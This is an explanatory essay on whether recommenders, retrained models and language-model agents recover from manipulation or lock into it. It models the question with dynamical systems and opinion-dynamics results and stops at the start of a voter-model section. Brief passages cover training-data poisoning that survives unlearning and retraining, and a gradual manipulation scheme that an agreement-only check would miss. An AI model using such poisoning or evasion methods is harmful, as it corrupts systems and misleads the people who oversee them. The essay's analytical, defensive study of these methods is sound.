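# Do adaptive AI systems recover from manipulation or lock into it?

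## What would count as recovery, and what as lock-in?

An adaptive AI system changes its behaviour in response to its interactions after deployment. Examples include video recommenders that update with every click, chatbots that developers retrain on user feedback, and software agents that keep notes on past tasks. Anyone who can fake these interactions can distort the system's behaviour, and corrupted drift is the gradual change that results. Much of the mathematics for what happens after the faking stops comes from ecology and from physicists' models of how opinions spread.

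Suppose a group of bot accounts spends a week clicking on conspiracy clips and playing them to the end. A video recommender that ranks clips by predicted watching starts showing more of them to everybody. If the feed looks the way it would have looked anyway a month after the bots stop, the recommender has recovered. If it still shows the extra conspiracy clips, now to real viewers who watch them, it has locked in, meaning that the degraded state has persisted after the manipulation that caused it ended.

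### Disturb, release, wait, compare

Telling recovery from lock-in requires an experiment in which researchers disturb the system, stop the disturbance, wait, and then compare the system with a copy that has the same history up to the attack but was never attacked. Comparing the system before and after the attack isn't enough, because other events can change it too. If an election falls in the same month as a bot attack, for example, interest in conspiracy clips may rise even without the bots, and researchers would wrongly blame the bots for the increase.

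Software is easier to copy than a lake or an electorate, and a simulation can run twice from the same starting point. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned TikTok accounts so that several shared one history. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) did something similar on YouTube in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, but their comparison bot kept watching partisan clips, so it was not an undisturbed copy. For a trained model, the natural comparison is a copy that never saw the bad data. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning" (removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model), applies that standard to poisoned data by requiring unlearning to leave the model as retraining without the poison would.

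A definition of recovery also needs a time limit. Meyer (2015), in *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology*, points out that a system can be resilient over fifty years but not over twenty. A feed that takes three years to shed the effects of a week of false clicks does recover, but too slowly for most of its users.

### One resting point or two

An equilibrium is a state that the system's own updating leaves unchanged. It is stable if the effects of small pushes die out and unstable if they grow. The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of starting states that lead to it.

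Let $x$ be the slant of the feed, with −1 for the normal feed and +1 for one full of conspiracy clips. Here is a rule with a single stable equilibrium:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(-1 - x_t)$$

Each step closes a fifth of the gap to −1, wherever the feed happens to be, so every state lies in the basin of −1. The second term is a restoring force, a part of the updating rule that pulls the system back toward a reference state. Now compare a rule built from an equation that Meyer uses:

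$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(x_t - x_t^3)$$

The bracket is zero at −1, 0 and +1. It is negative just below 0, so the feed slides down to −1, and positive just above 0, so the feed climbs to +1. This makes −1 and +1 stable, while 0 is an unstable point that divides their basins. A recommender could behave like this if showing a kind of clip leads people to watch it, and their watching leads the recommender to show more of it.

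Push both feeds from −1 to 0.2 and let go:

| Steps after release | One stable point | Two stable points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | −0.61 | 0.46 |
| 10 | −0.87 | 0.82 |
| 20 | −0.99 | 1.00 |

Both systems started in the same state and received the same push. If the push had been a third smaller, moving the feed only to −0.2, the second system would have returned to −1 too. *Dynamical Diagnosis and Solutions for Resilient Natural and Social Systems* (2012) gives the general rule that a system comes back as long as the push leaves it inside the basin.

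Recovery time is how long the displacement takes to shrink by a stated fraction once manipulation ends. Meyer's convention is the time it takes to fall to $1/e$, about 37 per cent, of its starting size. By that measure, the first rule takes 4.5 steps. The second takes only 2 after a small push away from −1, because near −1 it closes 40 per cent of the gap per step. Someone who tested only small pushes would judge the second system sturdier, and would be badly wrong about large pushes.

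Bots push every day. In the two-point system, the pull back toward −1 is strongest at about −0.58, where it is 0.077 per step. Bots that add 0.05 per step never move the feed past that point, and it goes back when they stop. Bots that add 0.1 per step move the feed across 0 on the twenty-fifth step, and it recovers only if they stop before then. This is why Meyer treats a single shock and a series of small ones as separate problems. Recovery from a single shock depends on the width of the basin, while recovery from a series also depends on the strength of the pull along the way.

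Manipulation can also change the conditions under which a system runs. A ranking setting that favours sensational clips can be represented by a constant $\mu$ inside the bracket, giving $x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2\,(\mu + x_t - x_t^3)$. (Steady bot traffic enters the same way, so 0.1 per step corresponds to $\mu = 0.5$.) As $\mu$ rises toward 0.385, the lower equilibrium weakens and the feed recovers more slowly from small pushes. Ecologists call this critical slowing down and treat it as a warning. Slow recovery is also dangerous in itself because the next disturbance may arrive before the system has recovered from the last, as Schweitzer (2026) notes in *Resilience*. Above 0.385, the lower equilibrium disappears and the feed moves to the upper one. Setting $\mu$ back to 0 is not enough to bring the feed back down, because the upper equilibrium persists until $\mu$ falls below −0.385.

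A system shows hysteresis when its present state depends on the path it took, so that removing a cause does not undo its effect. Meyer distinguishes this from irreversible change, where the setting that would bring the system back is physically impossible to reach. Her example is a lake turned murky by phosphorus that would clear only if the inflow of phosphorus were negative. Dredging the bottom may still work. The number of false clicks likewise cannot fall below zero. If stopping them entirely does not restore the system, repair takes something else, such as counter-exposure, which means deliberately showing material that opposes the earlier manipulation.

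Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, found hysteresis in a simulated recommender. They started with real ratings, including those of 943 users and 1,682 films from MovieLens, and had each user repeatedly replace their oldest film with one of twenty recommended films. They measured inequality in the films' popularity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all films are equally popular and 1 when one film has every viewer. The coefficient was 0.67 in the original data. A setting that favoured popular films raised it to 0.88, and one that favoured obscure films lowered it to 0.31. Switching from the second setting to the first fully undid the equality, but the reverse switch undid only part of the concentration, because films that had lost their viewers had also lost the data the algorithm needed to recommend them.

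If users choose only from recommendations, a film with no viewers left is in an absorbing state, one that the system can enter but never leave. This is stronger than a stable equilibrium, which a system can leave after a large enough random disturbance. The standard example is the voter model, in which each agent copies a randomly chosen neighbour. Once all the agents agree, there is no dissenter to copy. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes a large-population version in which the random fluctuations are proportional to $\sqrt{x(1-x)}$, where $x$ is the share of agents holding one of two opinions. The fluctuations vanish at 0 and at 1, so the system cannot leave either state by chance. Escape requires something outside the copying rule, such as exploration, which means trying options that currently look worse to learn more about them.

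### Recovery to what?

So far "recovery" has meant a return to the old state, but *Modeling social resilience* (2023) reports that ecologists use the word both for a return to the earlier stable state and for arrival at a different one. The old state also may not deserve restoring. Schweitzer thinks that transforming a system is often more promising than reconstructing past conditions. A recommender that was already promoting mild nonsense before the bots arrived would pass the disturb-and-release test by returning to that behavior.

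People also call it recovery when the parts of a system come to agree again, as when an attack splits a population of users or software agents into camps and the camps merge after it ends. Most theorems about opinion dynamics concern this kind of recovery, because the usual models contain no truth for the agents to return to, since an opinion, as Starnini and colleagues define it, is a subjective view rather than a statement that is true independently of anyone. But a group can agree and still be wrong. Schweitzer describes experiments in which people estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. Their average is very close to the right figure when they answer independently, but when they see each other's answers, their estimates converge, sometimes on a wrong figure.

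The third meaning, and usually the one that matters, is return to what is true or wanted. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, show how far it can come apart from agreement. In their model one language model and $N-1$ people try to estimate an unknown number. Every person takes fresh, noisy measurements forever and also consults the language model, which builds its estimate from what the people report. People take its answer for independent evidence, although their own earlier reports are in it, and so they count the same evidence twice, then again on the next round. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the language model gives each person and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives the language model. If

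$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

the group converges on a false value with probability one, and its confidence keeps growing. With a hundred people, weights barely above 0.1 are enough. In simulation, with the product at 0.9, the runs converged toward the truth; at 1.1 all fifteen settled on something false.

In this model, early measurement noise leads the group astray without any attack. An undisturbed copy would go wrong too, quite possibly at a different value. Comparing the group with a copy therefore isolates the effect of manipulation, but whether the result is correct has to be checked separately against the facts. Qiu and colleagues also use "lock-in" more strictly, for a belief whose entrenchment is formally irreversible. Persistence after the manipulation ends is a weaker condition, but an experiment of finite length can observe it.

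### Where the damage sits

The single variable $x$ simplifies a real recommender, which consists of a model, a log of past data from which its owner will train the next model, and the people and other agents around it. Damage can occur in any of the three. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) covers the same three parts by sorting feedback loops according to what a system's decisions alter: the individual's actual characteristics, the recorded features, the outcomes, the training data and model, or who uses the system. As an example of the last, if speech recognition works badly for non-native speakers, they stop using it, the new recordings come only from native speakers, and the next model may be even worse for the people who left.

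Deleting bad records does not change a model already trained on them. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) distinguishes eliminating improperly used data from eliminating its effects on the model. Tracing the effect of any one piece of data on a fully trained model is hard. *Position* cites tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which the unlearning methods received all the poisoned samples and still often failed to remove the behaviour those samples had induced.

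Replacing the model leaves the poisoned data in the log. Retraining from scratch is the gold standard only if all of that data has been found. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) reports that retraining performs poorly when 80 per cent or less of the poisoned data has been identified, even if only 1 per cent of the training set is poisoned. The new model learns the attacker's trigger from the samples that were missed, as *Potion* (2024) also stresses.

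A toy calculation gives a feel for the sizes. Suppose the owner retrains the recommender every week on the log, and every week fresh records, with the slant of the model then running, replace a tenth of the log. Write $m$ and $d$ for how far the model and the log are from those of the undisturbed copy:

$$m_{t+1} = d_t, \qquad d_{t+1} = 0.9\,d_t + 0.1\,m_t$$

After a long attack, the model's slant $m$ and the log's slant both equal 1. If the model is reset but the log is left alone, $m$ is back at 1 within a week, and both then settle at 0.91. If the log is cleared but the model is left alone, both settle at 0.09. Neither repair brings the slant to zero, because users in this example click on whatever appears and nothing pulls the system toward its old state. If users' own tastes instead halved the slant of each week's new records, the damage would shrink by about 5 per cent a week even without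 repair, halving in roughly fourteen weeks. Such tastes are an anchor, a source of restoring force that the manipulation cannot change.

After a month of conspiracy clips promoted by bots, some viewers may come to like them, and their genuine clicks will train even a clean model with a clean log to serve more. It is unclear whether that feed should count as broken, since it correctly predicts what people now want, but they want it because of the bots. Damage can also persist in institutions. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of how organisations abandon algorithms, borrows the term "algorithmic imprint" for effects on practices and norms that outlast the software. It found no sign that employers had revisited résumés rejected by a hiring tool they later dropped, or that agencies had reopened child welfare investigations closed on an algorithm's advice. Exam boards that gave up algorithmic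 grading, however, withdrew the grades and issued revised ones based on teachers' assessments.

### What stands in for an agent

Several of the exact results about recovery come from models of opinion, so applying them to an AI system requires identifying what holds the opinion. One candidate is a user whose opinion shifts with what a recommender shows them, as in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018). The other is a learner, such as a language model in conversation with other language models, that copies what it encounters or weighs it against what it already holds.

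This is an analogy that the evidence has to test. Even for humans, Starnini and colleagues call the data sparse compared with the abundance of models. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) describes a more basic difference for language models. Classical agents follow a fixed rule, whereas a language model receives a description of its situation in words, and its response is not specified in advance.

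Sometimes the output fits a rule anyway. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted conversations between language models to two classical rules. Under DeGroot's, each agent moves to a weighted average of its neighbours' opinions. Friedkin and Johnsen's adds a pull toward the agent's own starting opinion:

$$x_i(t+1) = s_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1 - s_i)\,x_i(0)$$

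The weight agent $i$ gives agent $j$ is $w_{ij}$, and the susceptibility $s_i$ is the share of the update that comes from others. DeepSeek V3 followed both rules closely, and Mistral Large fitted worst. The estimated susceptibilities were 0.98 for Mistral Large and 0.82 for GPT-4o mini, which leaves about 2 and 18 per cent of each update tied to the starting opinion. If those figures carried over to an attack, the starting opinion would have a modest pull on GPT-4o mini and almost none on Mistral Large. These models are now several generations old, and other experiments had different results. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) cites work by Yazici and colleagues in which interacting language models failed to reach the consensus that DeGroot's rule predicts. It also cites studies of small groups that did follow the classical rules.

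The classical rules also leave out the biases built into language models. According to research reviewed in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), language-model agents tend to drift toward these biases, although they can also reproduce classical effects such as a committed minority winning over the majority. After an attack, a built-in bias could pull a group of agents away from the attacker's position and toward whatever their training favoured, which isn't necessarily their earlier position or the truth.

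## When do agents who listen only to similar views reunite after manipulation?

In a bounded-confidence model, each agent holds an opinion, usually a number between 0 and 1, and averages it only with opinions that differ from its own by at most $\varepsilon$, the confidence radius. An attack can push some agents' opinions more than $\varepsilon$ away from the others', and we can then use simple arithmetic to work out whether the group will reunite.

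### Two ways of averaging

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, agents meet in random pairs. If agents $i$ and $j$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$, both move toward each other:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j)$$

The number $\mu$ lies between 0 and ½, and at ½ the two agents meet halfway. If they differ by more than $\varepsilon$, nothing happens. The other standard model comes from Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*. Here all agents move at once, each to the average of every opinion within its radius, including its own:

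$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t), \qquad N_i(t) = \{\,j : |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le \varepsilon\,\}$$

Once the agents have formed camps more than $\varepsilon$ apart, with everyone in a camp holding the same opinion, no opinion changes again, because each agent averages only opinions identical to its own. *Noise-based control of opinion dynamics* (Su, Chen and colleagues, 2018) includes a lemma that the Hegselmann–Krause model always reaches such a state after finitely many steps, wherever it starts. The final state may have one camp or several.

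Suppose 100 agents all hold an opinion of 0.5, and each listens only to agents within 0.25 of its own opinion. A manipulator moves 50 of them to 0.7 and leaves. The two camps are 0.2 apart, so every agent still hears every other, and one Hegselmann–Krause step brings all 100 to 0.6. The agents agree again, but the 50 who were manipulated have recovered only half of their 0.2 displacement, and the other 50 are now 0.1 from their original opinion. The average opinion was 0.6 when the manipulator left, and it stays there. Random pairwise meetings in the Deffuant–Weisbuch model also lead to agreement at 0.6, because each meeting leaves the pair's average unchanged.

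Had the manipulator moved the 50 agents to 0.8, the gap would have been 0.3 and the split permanent.

The agents do not return to their old position in either case because nothing in these rules favours 0.5 over any other point. Every consensus is an equilibrium, and averaging spreads a small push over the group without undoing or amplifying it. A manipulator can therefore move the whole group from 0.5 to 0.9 in four rounds by moving half the agents up by 0.2, waiting one step, and repeating. An observer who checks only for agreement at the end of each round would find nothing wrong.

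A single well-placed agent can undo the otherwise permanent split. An extra agent at 0.65, between the camps at 0.5 and 0.8, hears both camps and is heard by both. At each step, each camp moves one fifty-first of the way toward the middle. The gap between the camps falls below 0.25 at the tenth step, and at the eleventh all 101 agents stand at 0.65. Intermediate opinions matter in the pairwise model too. In simulations described by Starnini and colleagues, more agents joined the central camps when $\mu$ was small, because moderates stayed in between long enough to bring outlying agents within reach. With fast updating, the moderates moved to the centre too soon, leaving the outlying agents out of reach.

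### Signals that never move

So far the manipulator has pushed once and left, but many real campaigns keep broadcasting the same position. The simplest way to model them is to add zealots, agents that influence others but never change their own opinion. Writers on bounded confidence usually call them radicals. In *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders* (Hegselmann, 2014), a charismatic leader is a single zealot whom everyone within reach counts several times. *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) later treated such groups and leaders together with other constant signals.

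If zealots at 0.7 join the 100 agents at 0.5, every agent hears them and the whole group moves to 0.7. More zealots only make this faster. When the zealots leave, the group stays at 0.7. Zealots at 0.8 would have no effect, because the agents don't listen to views that far from their own.

When opinions are spread out, adding zealots can reduce the number of agents they win over. Hegselmann simulated 50 ordinary agents with evenly spaced opinions and between 1 and 50 zealots at 0.9. For some radii, a few zealots won over nobody, a larger number won over everybody, and a still larger number won over fewer agents. A simpler example shows how this can happen. It has 50 agents at 0.5 and 50 at 0.7, with a radius of 0.25 and zealots at 0.9. At first, only the agents at 0.7 hear the zealots.

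| Zealots at 0.9 | Ordinary agents who end at 0.9 | Where the others end |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 100 | – |
| 600 | 50 | 0.60 |

Five zealots pull too weakly to stop the agents at 0.7 from moving down to their neighbours and out of the zealots' reach. Sixty zealots hold those agents in the middle, where the agents draw the other half up. Six hundred zealots pull the agents at 0.7 up to 0.86 in a single step, while the other half has only reached 0.6, so the two halves are too far apart to influence each other. A huge bot campaign may therefore do less damage than a moderate one, but the damage is just as permanent.

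Hegselmann ran each setting only once, always from the same evenly spaced start, and noted this as a caveat. Goddard, Gooding and colleagues (2021) found similar effects in models with random noise in *Noisy bounded confidence models for opinion dynamics*, so his results are less likely to be an artefact of that one start.

If someone tries to repair the damage by countering one group of zealots with another, the outcome is hard to predict. *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics* (Glass and Glass, 2020) finds that small changes in the parameters can shift all the ordinary agents from one stubborn group to its rival. In many cases, the group that did best was moderate in size and held a position between the center and the extremes.

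Contact with zealots may also make people less open-minded. Hegselmann modelled this by letting agents average their radii as well as their opinions, with the zealots' radius fixed at zero. This protected some agents during the campaign, because their shrinking radius put the zealots out of reach sooner. But it makes recovery harder. If 100 zealots at 0.7 join the 100 agents at 0.5, the agents' radius halves at every step, from 0.25 to 0.125, 0.063 and 0.031, while their opinions move to 0.6, 0.65 and 0.675. If the zealots leave after three steps, an agent still at 0.5 is 0.175 away, which is within the original radius but far outside the new one.

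### A pull toward the truth

A constant signal can also be a true one. Hegselmann and Krause (2006), in *Truth and Cognitive Division of Labour*, gave some or all agents a direct pull toward a true value $\tau$, to represent evidence that they gather for themselves. Douven and Hegselmann (2021), in *Mis- and Disinformation in a Bounded Confidence Model*, write the rule as

$$x_i(t+1) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|N_i(t)|}\sum_{j \in N_i(t)} x_j(t) + \alpha\,\tau$$

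where $\alpha$ is the weight of the evidence. The evidence term has no cutoff, so it reaches an agent however wrong that agent is. It is also beyond the manipulator's control, which makes it an anchor.

In the earlier example of a permanent split, 50 agents are at 0.5 and 50 are at 0.8. If the truth is 0.5 and every agent has $\alpha = 0.1$, the upper camp moves to 0.77 and then to 0.743, which is close enough for the two camps to listen to each other. At the third step all 100 agents reunite at about 0.61, and their displacement from the truth then shrinks by a tenth at each step.

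Hegselmann and Krause's Funnel theorem shows more generally that, under rather weak conditions on how the agents influence each other, the group reaches a consensus on the truth if every agent has some pull toward it, however small. Their Leading-the-pack theorem shows that under certain conditions one truth seeker can bring everyone else to the truth, but this can take a very long time. If one of the 50 displaced agents has a pull of 0.1 and the other 99 agents have none, that agent slowly pulls its camp down until it can hear both camps and link them. The camps merge after 47 steps, at about 0.64. The group then closes a tenth of a per cent of its remaining distance to 0.5 per step, so its displacement takes about a thousand steps to fall to $1/e$ of its value at the merger. When all 100 agents seek the truth, the same fall takes between nine and ten steps after the merger.

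When only some agents seek the truth, only they are guaranteed to reach it. *On the Hegselmann-Krause conjecture in opinion dynamics* (2014) proves, under mild assumptions, that all truth seekers converge to the truth even when the other agents distract them. But if none of the 50 agents at 0.8 seeks the truth, they remain at 0.8 forever while the truth seekers stay at 0.5.

Zealots whose opinions are close enough to be heard can keep even truth seekers away from the truth for as long as they broadcast. With 25 zealots at 0.7 and 100 agents who each have a pull of 0.1 toward the truth at 0.5, the group settles at about 0.63. When the zealots leave, it returns to 0.5, closing a tenth of the remaining distance per step. Without the pull, the group would have moved to 0.7 and stayed there after the zealots left.

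### Random noise

Agents with no access to the truth may still reunite if their opinions fluctuate at random. In *Noise Leads to Quasi-Consensus of Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, Su, Chen and Hong (2015) added an independent random number with mean zero to each agent's opinion at every step, setting any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. This noise makes exact agreement impossible, so they studied near-agreement, in which no two agents differ by more than $\varepsilon$. They proved that noise no larger than half the radius always produces near-agreement in finite time, from any starting state. For radii up to one third, they also proved that the group cannot stay in near-agreement if the noise sometimes exceeds half the radius in both directions.

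The noise threshold is $\varepsilon/2$ because once all the agents are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, they all compute the same average and differ at the next step only by their noise. If each agent's noise is at most $\varepsilon/2$ in size, no two agents can end up more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Larger noise can separate two agents by more than $\varepsilon$, so that they stop listening to each other.

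Agents reach near-agreement when the noise happens to push the lower agents up and the upper agents down for long enough to bring them all within reach of each other. The chance of this starting at any moment is small but never falls below a fixed positive number, so it eventually happens. The proof gives no useful limit on how long this takes in a large group, but it did happen in simulations. With 20 agents and a radius of 0.2, the agents settled into three camps without noise but merged into one with noise of at most 0.02.

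In a 2018 paper, Su and colleagues proved that adding noise to the opinions of only some agents, or even just one, is enough to reunite the group. The critical noise strength is the full radius for a single noisy agent and half the radius for two or more. Adding the noise doesn't require knowing anyone's opinion. A platform could in principle try this by showing a few users randomly chosen material, but real users might ignore it, whereas noise in the model moves opinions directly.

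However, Su, Chen and Hong also proved that once noise has produced agreement, the group's common opinion wanders over the whole scale and reaches both ends infinitely often. In a group of 100 with noise spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the average typically moves by about 0.006 per step, so it takes roughly 300 steps to drift by 0.1. Noise can bring the camps at 0.5 and 0.8 together, but any return to 0.5 is temporary.

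Stronger noise can erase an attack's influence but also prevent agreement. *Macroscopic Noisy Bounded Confidence Models with Distributed Radical Opinions* (Kolarijani, Proskurnikov and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) proves that, in a version with infinitely many agents, the distribution of opinions converges exponentially fast to a stationary one above a certain noise level. If zealots leave such a population, their influence fades at that rate. But in this model the stationary distribution without zealots is an even spread of opinions over the whole scale. These results depend on how a model treats the ends of the scale. Goddard and colleagues found that when opinions cannot pass 0 or 1, which they consider closest to the original model, even weak noise lets a central camp form if the radius is large. When 0 and 1 are joined in a circle, a common mathematical convention, opinions stay evenly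 spread.

### Contact with the like-minded

All of this assumes that agents who could influence each other actually meet, but a platform that favours like-minded contact makes such meetings rarer. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion polarization*, added this bias to the Deffuant–Weisbuch model. They chose agent $i$ at random, then chose its partner $j$ with a probability proportional to $d_{ij}^{-\gamma}$, where $d_{ij}$ is the difference between the two opinions and $\gamma$ is the strength of the bias. At $\gamma = 0$ every partner is equally likely.

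The 500 simulated agents started with opinions spread randomly over the scale. With a radius of 0.35 and no bias, they formed a single camp. With a bias of 1.3 or more, some runs split. A population can also split without an attack or a bias, because the original model produces about $1/(2\varepsilon)$ large camps. This is another reason to compare an attacked group with an undisturbed copy.

The delay may matter more than the extra splits. At a radius of 0.4, the time to settle grew roughly as $\exp(\gamma^{3.4})$, so settling took about fifty times as long at a bias of $\gamma = 1.5$ as with no bias. The delay can be far longer after an attack, because the camps are already tight. For example, one Hegselmann–Krause step reunited the two camps at 0.5 and 0.7. In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, about half of all meetings are between these camps without bias, but only about one in two thousand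 are when $\gamma = 1$. (The second figure depends on the smallest difference used in the formula, which Sîrbu and colleagues set at 0.0001 to avoid dividing by zero.) The group still ends in agreement at 0.6, but anyone who checked after a few thousand meetings would see two camps and might conclude that the split was permanent.

Sîrbu and colleagues also started some runs with a gap in opinions around 0.5, so nobody held a middle opinion. Agreement then required a larger radius, and the effect of the gap added to that of the bias. An attack that drew moderates toward the extremes would leave such a gap. The bias in these simulations is fixed in strength, but recommenders that learn from clicks adjust what they show as people respond, which adds another feedback loop.

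### Why a stronger correction can fail

Suppose that people held an accurate opinion of 0.9 until an attack moved them all to 0. In the model from *On personal recommendations in social networks* (Grünter, Johansson and Fontan, 2026), repeatedly telling everybody 0.9 fails to correct them, while a weaker message succeeds.

Their opinions run from −1 to 1. At each step an agent combines the average of its neighbours' opinions, with weight $a$, and a response to a recommendation $u$, with weight $1-a$. The response is

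$$\psi(x,u) = u\,e^{-\kappa (u-x)^2}$$

where $\kappa$ is the agent's sensitivity to disagreement. There is no sharp cutoff, but the response fades quickly as the recommendation gets further from the agent's opinion.

If everyone holds the same opinion $x$, averaging with neighbours changes nothing, and the group is at rest when

$$x = u\,e^{-\kappa (u-x)^2}$$

One solution is always $x = u$, where everyone has accepted the recommendation. The right-hand side, plotted against $x$, is a bell-shaped curve with its peak at $x = u$. The group rests wherever this curve crosses the diagonal, so any other crossing is another solution. For a modest $u$, the left side of the bell stays above the diagonal, so a group that starts low climbs all the way to $u$. As $u$ rises, the bell moves right and part of its left side sinks toward the diagonal.

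A second resting point appears when the curve just touches the diagonal. There the curve's slope is 1, which gives

$$2\kappa\,x\,(u-x) = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{u}{2} - \sqrt{\frac{u^2}{4} - \frac{1}{2\kappa}}$$

Substituting this $x$ into the resting condition gives an equation for $u$ alone. With a sensitivity of 4, the solution is $u = 0.7835$, and the curve touches the diagonal at $x = 0.223$. When $u$ is above 0.7835, the touching point splits into two crossings, the lower one stable and the upper one unstable (a fold bifurcation). For $u = 0.9$, the resting points are 0.05 (stable), 0.5475 (unstable) and 0.9 (stable), so anyone below 0.5475 who hears 0.9 ends near 0.05.

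The order of messages therefore matters. The next table shows where people who start at 0 end up if their neighbours and the recommendation have equal weight ($a = 0.5$):

| Recommendation | Final opinion |
|---|---|
| 0.7 throughout | 0.70 |
| 0.9 throughout | 0.05 |
| 0.7 for 14 steps, then 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 for 15 steps, then 0.9 | 0.90 |

In another case of hysteresis, people stand at 0.51 after 14 steps of the milder message. This is still below the unstable point, so the stronger message sends them back down. One more step of the milder message takes them to 0.56, and from there 0.9 draws them up.

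For counter-exposure, the lesson would be to begin with material that differs only moderately from what people now believe, and to move on once they have moved. Grünter and colleagues derived the best schedule for a target of 1. Each person should receive

$$u = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{x}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{x^2}{4} + \frac{1}{2\kappa}}\right\}$$

With a sensitivity of 4, someone at 0 should hear 0.35, and someone at 0.5 should hear 0.68. This schedule provably brings everybody to the target from any starting point, and provably no other schedule does so faster. If the sensitivity is uncertain, assuming the highest plausible value is safe, but it means smaller steps and slower progress. In a simulation of 20 agents with a true sensitivity of 7, a schedule designed for a sensitivity of 3 failed to reach the target.

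The trap at 0.05 depends on a questionable feature of the model. When an agent rejects a recommendation, the response $\psi$ is close to zero, and averaging with zero pulls the agent's opinion toward 0. An agent at 0.4 who hears 0.9 therefore falls to 0.05. It would be at least as natural for a rejected message to leave the opinion unchanged. Changing the response to do this, so that agents move toward $u$ by $(1-a)(u-x)\,e^{-\kappa(u-x)^2}$ at each step, removes the second stable state. With the same numbers as before, a constant 0.9 then brings agents from 0 to within 0.1 of the target in 15 steps, and a graded series of messages does it in 8.

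Under a sharp cutoff, grading is necessary because an agent at 0.5 with a radius of 0.25 ignores a message at 0.8 but will follow one at 0.7 and then one at 0.8. In the altered smooth model, agents would recover without grading, but it still saves time. Grading requires knowing roughly where each person stands, whereas using random noise does not. Manipulators can use grading too, as the one who moved the group from 0.5 to 0.9 in four rounds did.

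### Is there really a cutoff?

An obvious objection to the permanent splits is that people do not suddenly go deaf at a fixed distance. Deffuant, Amblard and Weisbuch, in *Modelling Group Opinion Shift to Extreme*, made this criticism of their own field's standard model. Under the sharp rule, an opinion has its greatest influence just inside the radius and none just outside, which they called psychologically rather unrealistic. They replaced the cutoff with a weight that declines smoothly. An agent with opinion $x$ and uncertainty $v$ who meets an agent with opinion $x'$ moves to

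$$\frac{x + g\,x'}{1 + g}, \qquad g = e^{-(x-x')^2/v^2}$$

The weight $g$ is never exactly zero, so two camps of ordinary agents never entirely stop influencing each other. With an uncertainty of 0.25, an agent at 0.5 who meets one at 0.8 moves to 0.56, and the split that was permanent under the sharp rule closes quickly. But if the camps are 0.6 apart, each meeting moves an agent by only 0.002. In practice that may be as bad as a permanent split, especially if a platform also makes meetings between camps rare.

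Smoothness does not protect a group from extremists either. Deffuant and colleagues simulated 100 moderates on a scale from −1 to 1, with five extremists at each end whose uncertainty was 0.05. When the moderates' uncertainty was 0.1, most of them stayed near the centre. At 0.5 they split between the two ends. At 1.2 nearly all of them went to the same end, despite the equal number of extremists at each. A wide uncertainty radius helps camps reunite, but it also lets extremists influence people with more distant views.

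Researchers have begun to look for confidence radii in data. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026) estimated the opinions of Reddit and Twitter users from the sentiment of their posts or the reliability of the links they shared. They then measured the range of opinions among the people each user followed or replied to. These ranges were narrower than in networks that kept each user's number of links but shuffled the partners at random. The difference was moderate for replies on Reddit politics and on Covid-19, and users' contacts were most like-minded in the Twitter follower data.

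This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the study recorded who interacted with whom, whereas a confidence radius concerns whose opinion changes whose. A reply can be an attack on the other person's view, and users may absorb much that they read but never answer. The study also doesn't show whether influence has a sharp cutoff or declines smoothly with distance between opinions, since the way contact fell off with distance varied across datasets. To settle that, researchers would have to expose people to opinions at various distances from their own and measure how far their views moved.

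Luan and colleagues also found that many ranges were lopsided, usually extending further toward the local mainstream. If influence follows the same pattern, it could help recovery. Suppose an attack moves 20 of 100 agents from 0.5 to 0.8, the usual radius is 0.25, and the victims can hear opinions up to 0.35 below their own. At first only the victims can hear the other camp, so they move to 0.56. That brings them within the majority's radius, and everyone ends at 0.512. If only the majority had the longer reach, everyone would end at 0.608.

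## When does a population that copies its neighbours forget an attack?

Some choices have only two options, with no possible compromise. A software agent either uses a shared file format or it doesn't, and a user either passes on a rumour or doesn't. The voter model describes such choices. Each agent holds either the original opinion, −1, or the attacker's, +1. At each update, one randomly picked agent copies a randomly picked neighbour. A round consists of as many updates as there are agents, so each agent updates once per round on average.

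Magnetisation, a term from the physics of magnets, measures the balance between the two:

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N}$$

Here $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of agents at +1 and −1, and $N$ is the population size. The magnetisation is −1 when everyone holds the original opinion, 0 at an even split, and +1 when everyone holds the attacker's opinion.

### Copying alone

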